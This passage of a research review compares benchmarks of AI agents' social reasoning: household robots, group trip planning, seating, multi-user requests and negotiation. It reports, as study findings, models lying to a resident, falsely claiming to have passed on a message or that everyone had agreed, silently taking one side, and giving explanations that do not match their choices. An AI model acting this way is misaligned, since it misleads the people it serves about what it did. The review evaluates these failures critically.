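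Kawada's scores look much worse than those from S³IT's oracle test partly because the marking is stricter. A plan that follows 10 of 11 rules counts as wrong in Kawada's test, whereas a category with 10 of 11 equally strong wishes met would earn credit of 0.85 in S³IT. The four models are also fairly small or old, and stronger ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But neither factor explains the difference between seating and scheduling, since the same models were marked by the same rule in both. Circular tables seem to be hard in themselves, which fits the idea that wishes about neighbours require a harder search than wishes about chairs.

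### Help with navigation doesn't reveal who is lying

*SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also uses an oracle to separate physical from social difficulties, with a different result. It adapts the video game *Among Us*, in which crew members do jobs around a building while hidden impostors try to sabotage the work and eliminate them. The crew periodically vote on who they think the impostors are. Agents move through a grid of rooms, and an optional "planning oracle" suggests the best next step towards a job.

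The researchers first tested seven crew members without any impostors. GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest model, completed about half of its jobs without help and all of them when the oracle suggested what to do at each step. The other models also improved a great deal with the oracle's suggestions but still didn't complete everything.

They then ran games with five crew members and two impostors, with the planning oracle switched on. A crew member who votes at random chooses among six other players, two of whom are impostors, and is right 33% of the time. Across all pairings of six models, the crew members were right 29.9% of the time, and the best model reached 32%. In a separate experiment, the share of work completed fell from 0.46 to 0.30 as the building grew from 4 rooms to 16, but voting accuracy stayed near 33%.

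Shindo and colleagues conclude that poor navigation doesn't explain the agents' poor social reasoning in SocialGrid. In S³IT, by contrast, a correct description of the room also raised the scores for company and conflict. The two results are compatible because the oracles supply different information. S³IT's description shows who will be sitting next to whom, which the agent needs to know to apply its notes. SocialGrid's route gets an agent to its job but doesn't include information about what the other players have done.

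The low voting accuracy may also make the models look worse at judging people than they are. Each agent sees only part of the building and votes without discussion. In 15.7% of votes, the agent had little or no evidence, and in 62.8% it relied on weak signs such as erratic movement, which an honest player can also show when navigating poorly. Shindo and colleagues don't compare the models with people or with an ideal player who uses all the available evidence, so nobody knows how far above 33% a good player could get.

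The impostors won about 93% of games, and Shindo and colleagues accept that this may be partly due to the rules. All the models had open weights and between 14 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models.

### Newer models

Newer models have superseded all ten models in S³IT's main table, so its scores describe what models could do in 2025. The best evidence on newer models comes from related tests, which suggest that some of the difficulties have shrunk.

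Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* describes an 80-question test of reasoning about three-dimensional scenes. The scenes and questions are in text, so the test is closer to S³IT with the oracle than without it. GPT-5.5 answered 93.8% correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 88.8%. Nine of the 16 models made no mistakes on questions about how objects relate to one another. An agent needs this kind of reasoning to work out who is beside whom from a description.

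The models were less reliable with left and right. All 16 failed a question that asked for the direction to the left of a moving character. Snap also found that models did worse when the description of the scene was long. In an earlier run with six models, five failed to repair a crowded layout without moving things unnecessarily. A seating agent with 13 guests also has to handle a long description, and it often has to change one person's seat without moving the others.

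Models still make many mistakes when they have to use images. In Xu and colleagues' clothing shop test, where the agent is the seller, Gemini 3 Pro identified people's positions correctly 86.6% of the time, the best of 12 models. Claude Opus 4.6 was correct 70.8% of the time but made a sale to 62.5% of its customers, compared with 43.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. Better perception didn't guarantee more sales, although the difference in sales is uncertain because the test had only 32 episodes.

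Several of the leading models also did worse with three customers than with one. In one typical failure, the agent waited outside a fitting room while the other customers gave up and left. It could talk to any one customer without trouble, but it didn't divide its attention among them. Seating a group also requires considering several people at once, since a seat that suits one guest can be bad for the table as a whole.

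## Relationships that must be read from behaviour and history

S³IT's guests state their wishes when the agent asks, but people who live together often don't, because they expect each other to remember what they said last week or to notice what they are doing. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a household robot can work from such past remarks and current behaviour. In its opening example, a resident tying their shoes by the door says, "It's raining." The robot should fetch the resident's rain jacket if they have said on earlier mornings that they cycle to work and want it in wet weather, but fetch nothing if they have said that they drive and need no rain gear.

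The robot faces some of the same decisions as a host, though it doesn't draw up a seating plan. It has to choose whose request to serve when two people want different things and know what it may tell each of them about the other.

### A week in a simulated household

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, controls the robot. The benchmark has six editions, each covering one simulated week. Three follow ordinary households. Margaret and Arthur have been married for years, Theo and Aria are engaged, and Emily and Mina are roommates. The fourth edition focuses on requests that affect several people, and the fifth on safety. The sixth covers a Korean family's customs at Lunar New Year. The researchers also reversed some of these customs to check that models were following the stated rules.

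Each household edition has 150 scored episodes and each of the others has 100, for a total of 750. Another 210 unscored episodes provide background. For example, Margaret mentions a drink she likes on Tuesday, and the robot should remember it on Thursday.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each week's plan, the dialogue, the residents' likely reactions and the scoring criteria. Human reviewers corrected the plan before the model wrote the dialogue, and later checked that each episode tested the intended skill. Kim and colleagues drew the 15 skills from research in social psychology, sociology and cognitive science.

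Most episodes last two to four simulated minutes. The robot receives a 360-degree picture of the room and hears people nearby. It can speak, gesture, search rooms, carry objects and operate household devices. A second model, GLM-5.3 Flash, plays the residents. After the robot acts, this model picks a reaction from a prepared list, writes a new one if none fits, or leaves everyone silent.

The robot has some help in learning the residents' wishes. Before each episode, GPT-5.6 Sol reads the week's earlier scenes and stores lasting facts from them, such as preferences, schedules and house rules. The robot can search this store and gets up to ten facts for each query. These facts are similar to the notes that S³IT's agents write about their guests, except that another model writes them. The robot still has to decide when to search and how an old fact applies to the present situation.

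### Secrets, mistaken beliefs and competing requests

Three of the 15 skills are especially relevant to arranging people. One is *relationship modelling*, which means changing what the robot says and does according to who is asking. A delivery driver should learn nothing about the residents, and one resident's secret must not reach the person it concerns. In one episode, Theo tells the robot not to mention a wedding slideshow to Aria because he wants to surprise her. If she questions the robot, it must not reveal the slideshow, hint at it or lie.

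The ban on lying makes secrets harder to keep. In another episode, Margaret has told the robot in confidence that an old friend plans to stay. Arthur asks whether a friend is coming, and wants the blue guest towel prepared if so and put away if not. Either preparing the towel or putting it away would answer his question. GPT-6 Astra left it where it was and suggested that Arthur ask Margaret. Gemma 4 31B lied that it knew of no planned visits, then misled Arthur further by offering to put the towel away.

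*Theory of mind* here means keeping track of what each person has seen, heard and been told. Suppose one resident had a rotten apple thrown away while another was out. If the second resident later asks for the apple, the robot should explain that it is gone. In some episodes, a resident asks what someone else believes about them. For example, a resident who took the afternoon off without telling their partner might ask whether the partner thinks they are at work.

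*Negotiation and persuasion* covers conflicts of interest. Margaret asks the robot to leave an open notebook where it is because she is still checking the couple's plans. Arthur then asks the robot to hand it to him so he can look up their departure time. To pass, the robot must leave the notebook in place throughout, explain the conflict and offer an alternative, such as Arthur reading it there.

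Unlike the quarrels in S³IT, these are clashes over objects and information between people who otherwise get on.

### Current models do worst with several people

An episode counts as a success only if the robot meets every required criterion. The table below shows the percentage of successful episodes, averaged across the three household editions.

| Model | Households | Several people | Safety | Family customs | All 750 episodes |
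|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.8 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 83.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 84.0 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 87.0 | 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 86.0 | 82.0 | 80.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78.0 | 63.0 | 77.0 | 87.0 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.5 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.9 | 62.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 71.1 | 56.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.3 | 42.0 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
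| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 37.0 | 24.3 |

Every model did worst in the edition about several people, although GPT-6 Astra's score there was only one point below its score for safety. The order of the leading models is less certain. A score near 75% on 100 episodes has a standard error of about 4 points, so the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in that edition could be due to chance.

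Kim and colleagues created the edition about several people after early tests suggested that models struggled with such requests, and they deliberately filled it with the skills that looked hardest. Models also scored lower on those skills in the ordinary households, where the best models from six companies averaged 68.2% on them and 81.6% on the other ten skills.

Some failures had little to do with social judgement. An LLM judge also read each episode to decide whether the robot had been trying to do the right thing, whether or not it succeeded. In the edition about several people, GPT-6 Astra was judged to be trying to do the right thing in 90% of episodes but passed only 77%. In at least 13 of its 23 failures, then, it had the right idea but didn't carry it out fully. GPT-4o scored very low for a similar reason. It often wrote a suitable reply without using the speech tool, so the resident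 heard nothing.

### Remembering a fact and knowing who else knows it

The same six models averaged 87.4% on episodes about memory and personal preferences, but 66.1% on theory of mind. All six did better on memory. In a typical memory episode, Margaret asks for "my usual bowl" after both she and Arthur have described theirs, and the robot has to bring the blue one. Theory-of-mind episodes also depend on past events, but the robot has to work out who witnessed them. Scores on theory of mind ranged from 26.7% to 86.7%, the widest spread of the 15 skills.

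In about half the theory-of-mind failures by the leading proprietary models other than GPT-4o, a resident didn't know that someone else had moved an object and was about to act on its old location, and the robot didn't correct them in time. Sometimes the robot even confirmed the old location. This resembles the marble story, but a child who hears that story is asked directly where Sally will look. The robot may have to notice the resident's mistake and speak up without being asked, so a model that could answer the question correctly might still fail the episode.

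Two models made a related mistake in a safety episode, in which Nadia feels shaky and dizzy and asks for something sweet while her daughter Claire is in her bedroom. The robot has to bring Nadia food and get Claire to come. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both brought an apple, but they called to Claire from where she couldn't hear them. Claude Fable 5.2 then assured Nadia that it had told Claire. The robot's instructions explain how far its voice carries, so both models could have worked out that Claire didn't know.

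Kim and colleagues conclude that retrieving a memory doesn't ensure that a model can reason about other people's knowledge. The errors above support this, but the 21-point gap is harder to interpret. The memory store is designed to keep lasting facts such as preferences and routines, which the memory episodes need. It may be less likely to record that Arthur was out of the room when somebody moved a cup. An oracle test could settle this by giving the robot an accurate list of who had seen and heard what. If theory-of-mind scores stayed low, the difficulty would be in the reasoning.

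The benchmark also scores the two skills differently. A program scores most memory episodes by checking who holds which object at the end, while an LLM judge reads the robot's replies in at least half of the theory-of-mind episodes. Each skill has only about 30 episodes in the household editions, so if every model failed three that were unusually hard or badly written, the average for that skill would fall by 10 points.

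Searching memory more often wasn't enough. Grok 4.7 consulted the store more often than Claude Fable 5.2 did but passed fewer theory-of-mind episodes.

### Checks on the judge and the simulated residents

Programs alone decide 272 of the 450 household episodes. Most of the others need an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to compare the robot's replies with written criteria. To test the judge, three people independently marked 50 of these criteria. The judge agreed with the majority on 46 (92%), and all three people agreed on 45. The judge therefore agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, although with a sample of only 50, its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. When the researchers ran the judge again on all 273 of GPT-6 Astra's episodes that needed it, no outcome changed.

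A simulated resident could also spoil an episode by saying something unexpected. The researchers checked for this in 1,500 episodes, one full set each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Residents gave a reaction from the prepared list 84% of the time, gave a new one 10% of the time, and said nothing the remaining 6%. The new reactions changed a pass to a fail, or the reverse, in only six episodes.

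This makes scores more dependable, but it also keeps the interaction close to a script. The check covered only the two best models, and a clumsier robot might create more situations the writers hadn't foreseen. The check also can't show that real residents would react the same way, a doubt that applies to simulated people generally.

The researchers' employers have a commercial interest in the subject. Most of them work for Ludo Robotics or its parent company Krafton, which publishes the video game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. Ludo released version 0.2 of its robot system, Ludi, in October 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Krafton-backed Ludo Robotics releases robot intelligence model designed around human intent*). Kangwook Lee, one of the benchmark's authors, is Ludo's chief technology officer and Krafton's chief AI officer. Ludo's paper on the previous version, *Ludi0.1* (2026), describes training a model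 on ambiguous requests, corrections and interruptions, which are all among the benchmark's 15 skills.

The company therefore helped to define the ability it hopes to sell, though the results are not favourable to it. The researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on social situations, including episodes from Krafton's life-simulation game *inZOI*. Its score rose from 26.8% to 52.9%, still well below most models in the table. The training data included episodes built with the benchmark's own simulator and scoring program, and Kim and colleagues say the improvement isn't evidence of better social reasoning elsewhere. In the safety edition, the trained model aimed at the right response in 55% of episodes, down from 60% before training.

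### One right answer and a clean record

Each episode is designed to have one appropriate outcome, so most can be scored by program, but family life is seldom so clear. In one theory-of-mind example, a resident has told only the robot that they are ill and resting. When a housemate asks whether the resident is angry with them, the robot is supposed to explain that the resident is unwell. A more discreet robot might suggest asking the resident directly, since the resident chose not to tell the housemate. That response would fit the aim of relationship modelling, but it isn't the one the example requires. The researchers acknowledge that their criteria simplify situations in which several responses could be appropriate.

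The robot's mistakes also have no lasting effect. Before every episode, it receives a history in which an ideal robot said and did the right thing all week. If it tells Aria about the slideshow on Tuesday, Wednesday's episode starts as if she had never been told. This keeps the episodes independent, so one early error can't ruin many later scores. But trust between people depends on accumulated behaviour, and the benchmark doesn't test how a robot handles the consequences of its own mistakes. Theo might stop confiding in a robot that had let him down, and a robot that had made Aria suspicious would have to handle her next question differently.

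The software around the model, called the harness, has a large effect on its score. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2% of the episodes when Kim and colleagues tested it in the three household editions with a minimal harness. Clearer tools with better descriptions raised this to 67.0%, mainly because the model had been writing replies without speaking them aloud. Replacing the full text of every earlier scene with a searchable memory raised it to 77.4%, and fuller instructions and labels on people's faces raised it to 79.5%. The total gain of 33 points is larger than the 20-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-27B in the same editions.

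Giving every model the same harness makes the comparison fairer, but one design may not suit them all. The researchers used an automatic method to improve the instructions for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The new instructions included repeated reminders that people could hear only what the model said through the speech tool, and the model's score rose from 26.8% to 39.6%. The same method didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol, which already used its tools properly. Part of the difference between two models in the main table may therefore reflect how well the standard instructions suit each of them.

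Some features of the simulation make social perception easier than it would be in a real home. The robot always knows who is speaking, and simulated time pauses for as long as it thinks. When an episode tests whether the robot can read a mood, the resident shows at least two signs of it, and the mood is always clearly good or clearly bad. A guest like Ruth, who says she doesn't mind where she sits but looks slightly disappointed, would be much harder to read.

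### What faces add to words

*Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies mismatches between what people say and how they look. Its benchmark, AgentVISS, uses 240 scenes based on the first season of the television comedy *Friends*. In one, Chandler says he is fine, but his face and posture suggest he is unhappy. Monica notices and responds supportively.

Agents play the characters for up to 15 turns. They have synthetic pictures of the group and of each person's face, and an image-editing program redraws a face when the agent playing that character reports a visible change. Each character is also assigned a way of handling information, such as withholding or exaggerating it, and an attitude to conflict, such as competing or accommodating. Three LLM judges decide by majority vote whether the character stays in this role, responds to other people's signals and achieves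 a particular social result.

The seven models tested stayed in role easily, averaging 94.4 out of 100. Responding to signals, which Wan and colleagues call *interaction regulation*, was much harder. The agents averaged 49.6 when they first turned the pictures into written descriptions, and 31.2 when they worked directly from the pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the largest difference, scoring 71.8 with descriptions and 34.1 without.

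Human raters gave Claude Sonnet 4.6's written descriptions of the pictures an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 3, so poor perception doesn't explain its result. The researchers infer that the model can recognise a facial expression when asked to describe it, but often doesn't use the expression when deciding what to say. Weaker models also had trouble recognising what the pictures showed. Qwen3.5-9B's descriptions averaged 2.15 for individual portraits but only 1.20 for group pictures, a difference that would matter for an agent watching a whole dinner table.

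However, the marking rule may exaggerate the effect of written descriptions. To earn full marks for regulation, an agent must identify the other person's signal, explain what it means and then change its approach. The judges can look for this in the agent's speech or private thoughts, but they must not infer understanding from a suitable response alone. If Monica saw Chandler's face and simply sat down beside him, the agent playing her would lose marks. An agent whose prompt describes his face can easily repeat that description. Some of the 18-point gap may therefore reflect what agents write about others rather than how well they treat them.

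Scores for achieving a social result averaged 75.2 with written descriptions and 73.6 with pictures alone, so the agents' large disadvantage in regulation when they had only pictures barely affected whether they got what they wanted from the conversation. The judges also found regulation difficult to mark, and all three agreed on only 55.5% of those tasks, compared with 67.1% of the tasks about results.

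Agents with either kind of visual information did better at regulation than agents with text alone. This is partly built into the test, because the tasks call for responses to both speech and visible signals, and agents with text alone can't detect signals such as a frown. Better evidence comes from a subset of 85 tasks in which the social result itself depends on something visible, such as another character's gaze or posture. Visual information helped here too, but even with it the models averaged only 56.5, compared with 77.4 on the other 500 tasks about results.

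Regulation also became harder in larger groups. With written descriptions, the average score fell from 53.7 in scenes with two characters to 30.9 in scenes with five, though only four scenes were that large. The scenes also had different plots, so group size may not be the only cause. Researchers could test the effect of group size more directly by adding silent bystanders to a two-person scene and checking whether the agent still responded to the same frown.

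## When no plan can satisfy everyone

A host who understands every guest's wishes may still be unable to meet them all. If Omar, Lena and Tom all want to sit beside Priya, one will miss out, because she has only two neighbours. S³IT does not test this problem, because every dinner in it has a seating that meets all the wishes. In real groups, wishes often clash, and the organiser needs a rule for deciding who gives way.

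### Three rules for deciding who gives way

Suppose Omar, Lena and Priya are planning a day out together. Each scores every option by how much they would enjoy it.

| Option | Omar | Lena | Priya | Total | Lowest | Lowest ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 10% |
| Museum | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 | 4 | 57% |
| Shopping centre | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 100% |

An organiser who wants the highest total picks the beach, although Priya would hardly enjoy it. An organiser who wants to protect the worst-off person picks the museum, where the lowest number is 4. An organiser who wants everybody to be equally happy picks the shopping centre, even though all three friends would rather go to the museum. Philosophers call it *levelling down* when equality improves but everybody becomes worse off.

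Maximising the total and protecting the worst-off also have drawbacks. If Priya's tastes always differ from her friends', maximising the total can mean overriding her preferences on every outing. Protecting the worst-off can mean that the others lose a lot so that one person gains a little. If Priya's number for the museum were 2 instead of 4, the group would go to the shopping centre under this rule. Compared with the beach, Priya would gain two points, and Omar and Lena would lose 13 between them.

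All three rules also assume that one person's score of 4 means the same as another's. If Priya tripled her numbers, the museum would have the highest total, with 25 points against 22 for the beach. An organiser who adds up scores therefore gives people a reason to exaggerate. Simulated people don't exaggerate unless instructed to, so tests that use them rarely show whether an agent would notice exaggeration.

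### Compromises and splits in a group trip

*GroupTravelBench* counts a clash whenever a traveller likes something that a companion dislikes, and 77.4% of its tasks contain at least one. Food causes clashes in 56.2% of the tasks and transport in 25.4%. Easy tasks average 1.8 clashes and hard tasks average 14.5.

Many of these clashes are mild, such as when one traveller likes museums and a companion would rather avoid them. The count also leaves out some serious problems. If two people each insist on a different sight and there is time for only one, this counts as a clash only if one of them dislikes the other's choice.

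The agent can deal with a clash by asking someone to compromise. Some simulated travellers tend to agree, while others have instructions to refuse politely if they feel strongly about the matter. Nobody gives way more than twice, so the agent can't solve every problem by asking the same easy-going person to compromise.

The agent can also split the group for part of a day. Subgroups may visit different sights, eat in different restaurants and travel separately within a city, but everyone must use the same hotels and intercity transport.

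The benchmark adds up each traveller's points for the final plan, giving a utility u for each person. In a group of N people, the score for the whole group is

Group utility = (sum of everyone's u − split penalties) ÷ N

Splitting the group into K subgroups subtracts K − 1 points from its total. In the day out above, suppose Omar and Lena go to the beach while Priya goes to the museum alone and enjoys it as much as she would have with them. Their group utility is (10 + 9 + 4 − 1) ÷ 3, or 7.3, compared with 6.7 if everyone goes to the beach and 5.7 if everyone goes to the museum.

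A plan loses only one point for separating the travellers into two groups, and gains two for letting one more of them see a sight they insist on. Friends who are travelling mainly to spend time together might think this a bad trade.

A compromise does not lower the score, because the benchmark scores the plan against the traveller's updated preferences. If a man who insisted on the train agrees to fly, the flight scores the same two points that the train would have. He counts as fully satisfied, though a real traveller might feel that he had done the group a favour and expect one in return.

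Agents seldom used this free option. DeepSeek-V4-Pro obtained an average of 0.65 compromises per task and GPT-5.1 only 0.26. Across four models, 67% of tasks involved no successful compromise and 2% involved two or more. Some of the tasks without one didn't need a compromise, and some travellers would have refused, but the hard tasks offered plenty of opportunities. *GroupTravelBench* suggests that the models are poor at resolving even the clashes they can see.

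### A fairness score that can reward misery

A second formula measures how evenly the plan treats the travellers:

Group fairness = 100 × lowest u ÷ highest u

This is the last column of the day-out table, and it has the same weakness. The shopping centre scores 100 because the three friends enjoy it equally little, and so would a trip that gave every traveller a single point. Negative utilities cause another problem. If one traveller gets −4 points and the other gets −2, the formula gives a fairness score of 200, unless the marking program treats such cases separately.

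The score also depends on how many wishes people have. A traveller who insists on four things can earn at most 8 points from them, while one who insists on ten can earn 20. A plan that gave both travellers everything they asked for would score only 40. Dividing each person's points by the maximum possible from their own wishes would remove this effect.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest average fairness score, 54.2, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-Flash had the lowest, just under 42. It is hard to tell how poor these results are, because nobody knows how fair the best possible plan for each group would have been. The same problem affects group utility, which has no fixed maximum. Zou and colleagues could compare their agents' schedules with a perfect one, but a group trip has too many possible itineraries for a solver to find the best.

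Qwen3-30B scored 48.6 for fairness, slightly more than GPT-5.1's 48.1. But it averaged only half a round of conversation with the travellers per task, recorded 18% of their preferences and had one of the lowest scores for group utility. A model can therefore get an average fairness score if it serves everyone about equally badly.

Fairness fell from about 75 for pairs to about 35 for groups of six. *GroupTravelBench* interprets this as evidence that larger groups are harder to coordinate. Part of the fall would happen even if they were no harder, because a larger group is more likely to include both someone who does very well and someone who does very badly. If each traveller's utility were equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 15, the average fairness score would be about 73 for pairs and 48 for groups of six. The reported fall is steeper, so larger groups may well be harder for the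 agents, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

An LLM judge also rated how well each agent managed the conversation, including whether it noticed clashes and gave quieter travellers fair consideration. GPT-5.1 came second of the nine models on this rating, with 85.2 out of 100, but fifth for group utility. It was rated almost as highly as DeepSeek-V4-Pro for handling conflict, even though it obtained fewer than half as many compromises. The judge may have given high scores for tactful conversation that did little to improve the plan.

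Most of the plans would also have failed in practice. Each had to pass nine checks, such as whether the travellers had a hotel every night and whether sights were open when they arrived. No model passed all nine in more than 12% of its plans. The most common failure was leaving out a journey between two places in the same city. The scores for utility and fairness therefore mostly describe trips nobody could have taken exactly as written. The agent also had only one chance to produce a plan, so travellers couldn't ask for changes.

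### Taking sides without mentioning it

Someone who loses out can object only if they know the organiser had to make a choice. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested whether models mention such choices. They gave five small and mid-sized models a prompt with two opposing roles, such as buyer and seller or risk-seeker and risk-avoider. The prompt gave the roles equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. The models then answered ordinary requests, such as whether to bet a day's income on a horse race. In a separate test, the researchers asked directly whether the two roles were compatible.

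| What the response included | Asked about compatibility | Given an ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the roles could not both be satisfied | 33% | 7% |
| Some mention of a tension between them | 63% | 43% |
| No mention of a conflict | 4% | 50% |

Some of this difference is expected, because a question about compatibility prompts the model to look for a conflict. But the models could recognise the conflicts, and in half of the ordinary tasks they answered without mentioning them.

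When given conflicting roles, the models followed one and dropped the other in 45% of their answers. They offered a compromise in 30%, answered separately for each role in 23% and refused in 2%. Even the compromises often favoured one side. An LLM judge placed each answer on a scale between the two roles, and put 35% of the compromises away from the middle. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer and only 30% were balanced.

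An organiser that behaved this way might describe a seating plan as a compromise between Ruth and Daniel when it mostly suited Ruth. The experiment doesn't establish that models do this with real groups, because it used two roles in one prompt, with no real people to be disappointed by the answers. Larger models may also be more open about conflicts.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. The model gave separate answers more often when the prompt presented the roles one after the other, and was more likely to follow one role and ignore the other when the prompt blended their traits into a single description. If this carries over to seating, an agent might handle conflicting wishes differently depending on whether its notes list them guest by guest or merge them into a group summary.

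### When the rule is given

Models do better when somebody tells them whose wishes come first. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on serving several users at once. In one task, a chief executive might tell the model to halt a project and write an announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue the project and post updates on a personal blog. The model must follow the person with more authority and carry out the accepted instructions correctly.

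Conflict made nearly all the models less accurate, though by very different amounts.

| Model | Accuracy when users agree | Accuracy when users conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |

The best models can therefore apply a simple ranking of people fairly reliably. A family dinner usually has no such ranking, and the hard part is choosing a rule the guests would accept. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they test whether models follow explicit rules and leave combining preferences to future work. They also warn that ranking people by seniority could reinforce existing power inequalities if companies used it in real assistants.

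In another of their tasks, the agent had to find a meeting time that suited every required participant. GLM-5.3 succeeded most often, in 80.1% of cases. It succeeded in 85.2% of cases when participants disclosed their full availability and 75.0% when they disclosed only part of it. Llama-3-70B, a much older model, often settled on a time before asking for missing information. In one example it said everyone had agreed, although a participant had reported a conflict. This is a more serious failure than an unfair plan, because the person who can't come may not realise anything needs fixing.

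Being open about a clash can cause harm. If Tom asks why he isn't beside Priya, an honest explanation might reveal what she said about him in confidence. Yang and colleagues tested a related problem, in which models had to guard restricted information but still answer requests from people entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed almost nothing it shouldn't have, but scored only 60.4 for answering legitimate requests. A host needs to avoid both faults. It could, for example, tell Tom without repeating Priya's complaint that not every wish could be met.

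### Explanations that don't match the choice

An agent's explanation of its decision may not describe how it weighed people's wishes. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, created 1,500 imaginary groups of four people who had rated 25, 50 or 75 items from 0 to 100. Four small models each recommended ten items to every group and explained their method. The researchers compared these recommendations with those from several fixed rules, which included adding up the ratings, counting ratings above a threshold, judging each item by its lowest rating to protect the worst-off person (*least misery*), and judging each item by its highest rating (*most pleasure*).

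Three of the models generally produced lists closest to those from adding up the ratings. Their explanations usually mentioned averages instead, but both methods pick the same items because every item had four ratings.

Other explanations were harder to justify. With 25 items, Gemma 3's lists were most similar to those produced by the "most pleasure" strategy, but 74% of its explanations mentioned averaging. For Llama 3.1, 76% of explanations mentioned popularity without defining it. With 75 items, 64% of Mistral NeMo's explanations mentioned diversity, although the items were identified only by number, with no descriptions to show whether they differed.

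Similar lists can't prove which method a model used, because the rules often recommend many of the same items. The study is still a good reason to check an agent's plan directly instead of relying on its explanation of why the plan is fair. A program could calculate how each guest fares under the proposed seating and a few alternatives, and show the organiser who would gain or lose from each change.

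### What people consider fair

Formulas can show who gains and who loses, but people have to decide whether the result is acceptable. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) asked 284 people to rate the fairness of restaurant recommendations for imaginary groups of five, on a scale from −3 to 3. Each participant saw recommendations from only one method.

| Method | Average fairness rating |
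|---|---|
| A language model picks a rule for each group | 0.82 |
| Members take turns choosing | 0.61 |
| Highest total | 0.51 |
| Least misery | 0.48 |
| Most ratings above a threshold | 0.28 |
| Majority | 0.20 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 |

Individual ratings varied widely, and the overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The make-up of the group affected ratings much more than the method did, and it also affected which method people preferred. In groups with two opposing camps, participants rated the language model's choices as fairer than choices based on the highest total rating or on the number of ratings above a threshold. The model chose the "most pleasure" method only for groups whose members had similar tastes, where pleasing one person was likely to please the others.

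These results suggest that a benchmark shouldn't define fairness by the same formula for every group. However, the study included only 16 groups, and its participants were outsiders with no stake in the plans. Priya might judge a plan differently if she were spending the day at the beach herself.

The language model that picked the rules was a version of OLMo 3 7B that the researchers had trained on ratings from an earlier survey. Without this training, models were unreliable judges of fairness. Llama 3.1 8B gave recommendations an average rating of 1.82, while people in the earlier survey gave an average of 0.55, and its ratings varied far less than theirs. The original OLMo model was too harsh, with an average of −0.18. Both models are small, but LLM judges in any benchmark could make similar errors when rating whether an agent has treated a group fairly.

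### Representing one person

An agent may also work for just one of the people involved. Its task is then to get a good result for that person, and an equal division may count as mediocre. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, tests whether such agents can arrange a meeting with another person's agent and buy a product from a seller on their user's behalf. The other side always wants the opposite, so the meeting times that suit the user best suit the other person least.

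The benchmark's main score, *outcome optimality*, is the share of the available value that the agent wins for its user. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £100 and the seller would accept £60. Then

Outcome optimality = (£100 − price) ÷ (£100 − £60)

A price of £90 scores 0.25, an equal split at £80 scores 0.5, and £60 scores 1. For meetings, the calculation uses numerical ratings of how much the user likes each possible time. The agent receives these ratings at the start, so it doesn't have to find out what its user wants.

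An agent can get a good result by luck if the other side happens to make a generous offer. A separate score, *due diligence*, therefore measures how often the agent did what a sensible representative would have done at each step. A sensible representative gathers information before acting, opens with a proposal that favours the user and concedes only after trying better options. Microsoft combines the two scores as follows, with 0.5 as the dividing line:

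| | Low diligence | High diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | Lucky | Robust |
| Poor outcome | Negligent | Ineffective |

The four models tested nearly always completed the task, but often on poor terms. In the marketplace, they gave away almost all the available value. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of these tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were ineffective in about 90%, meaning they negotiated carefully but still got a bad price. A single score for outcomes would have hidden this difference. The models did better with meetings, and Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90% of those tasks. Telling GPT-5.4 to pursue the user's interests raised its outcome score by 0.21 for meetings and 0.12 for purchases.

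Gemini 3 Flash was the most successful model at arranging meetings, but it also played the other side in every negotiation, so in its own tests it was negotiating with a copy of itself.

The scoring rules suit a purchase from a stranger better than an arrangement among friends. Ruth's agent would score 1 for getting her the most convenient time for a family meeting, even if Daniel had to miss work. Microsoft acknowledges that its measures ignore relationships and that compromise is sometimes the right outcome. For example, pushing too hard for a convenient meeting with a senior executive could damage a relationship that matters more than the meeting's timing.

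### Limits on what an agent may give away

A representative also needs to know what it may concede and what it may reveal. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests this with 1,764 scenarios involving purchases, refunds, bills and similar disputes. In one, an agent negotiates a $5,450 hospital bill for Ethan. It may accept $2,650 or less without asking him, must consult him about anything between that and $3,600, and must refuse anything higher. It also knows that he has just inherited money, which he has told it not to mention.

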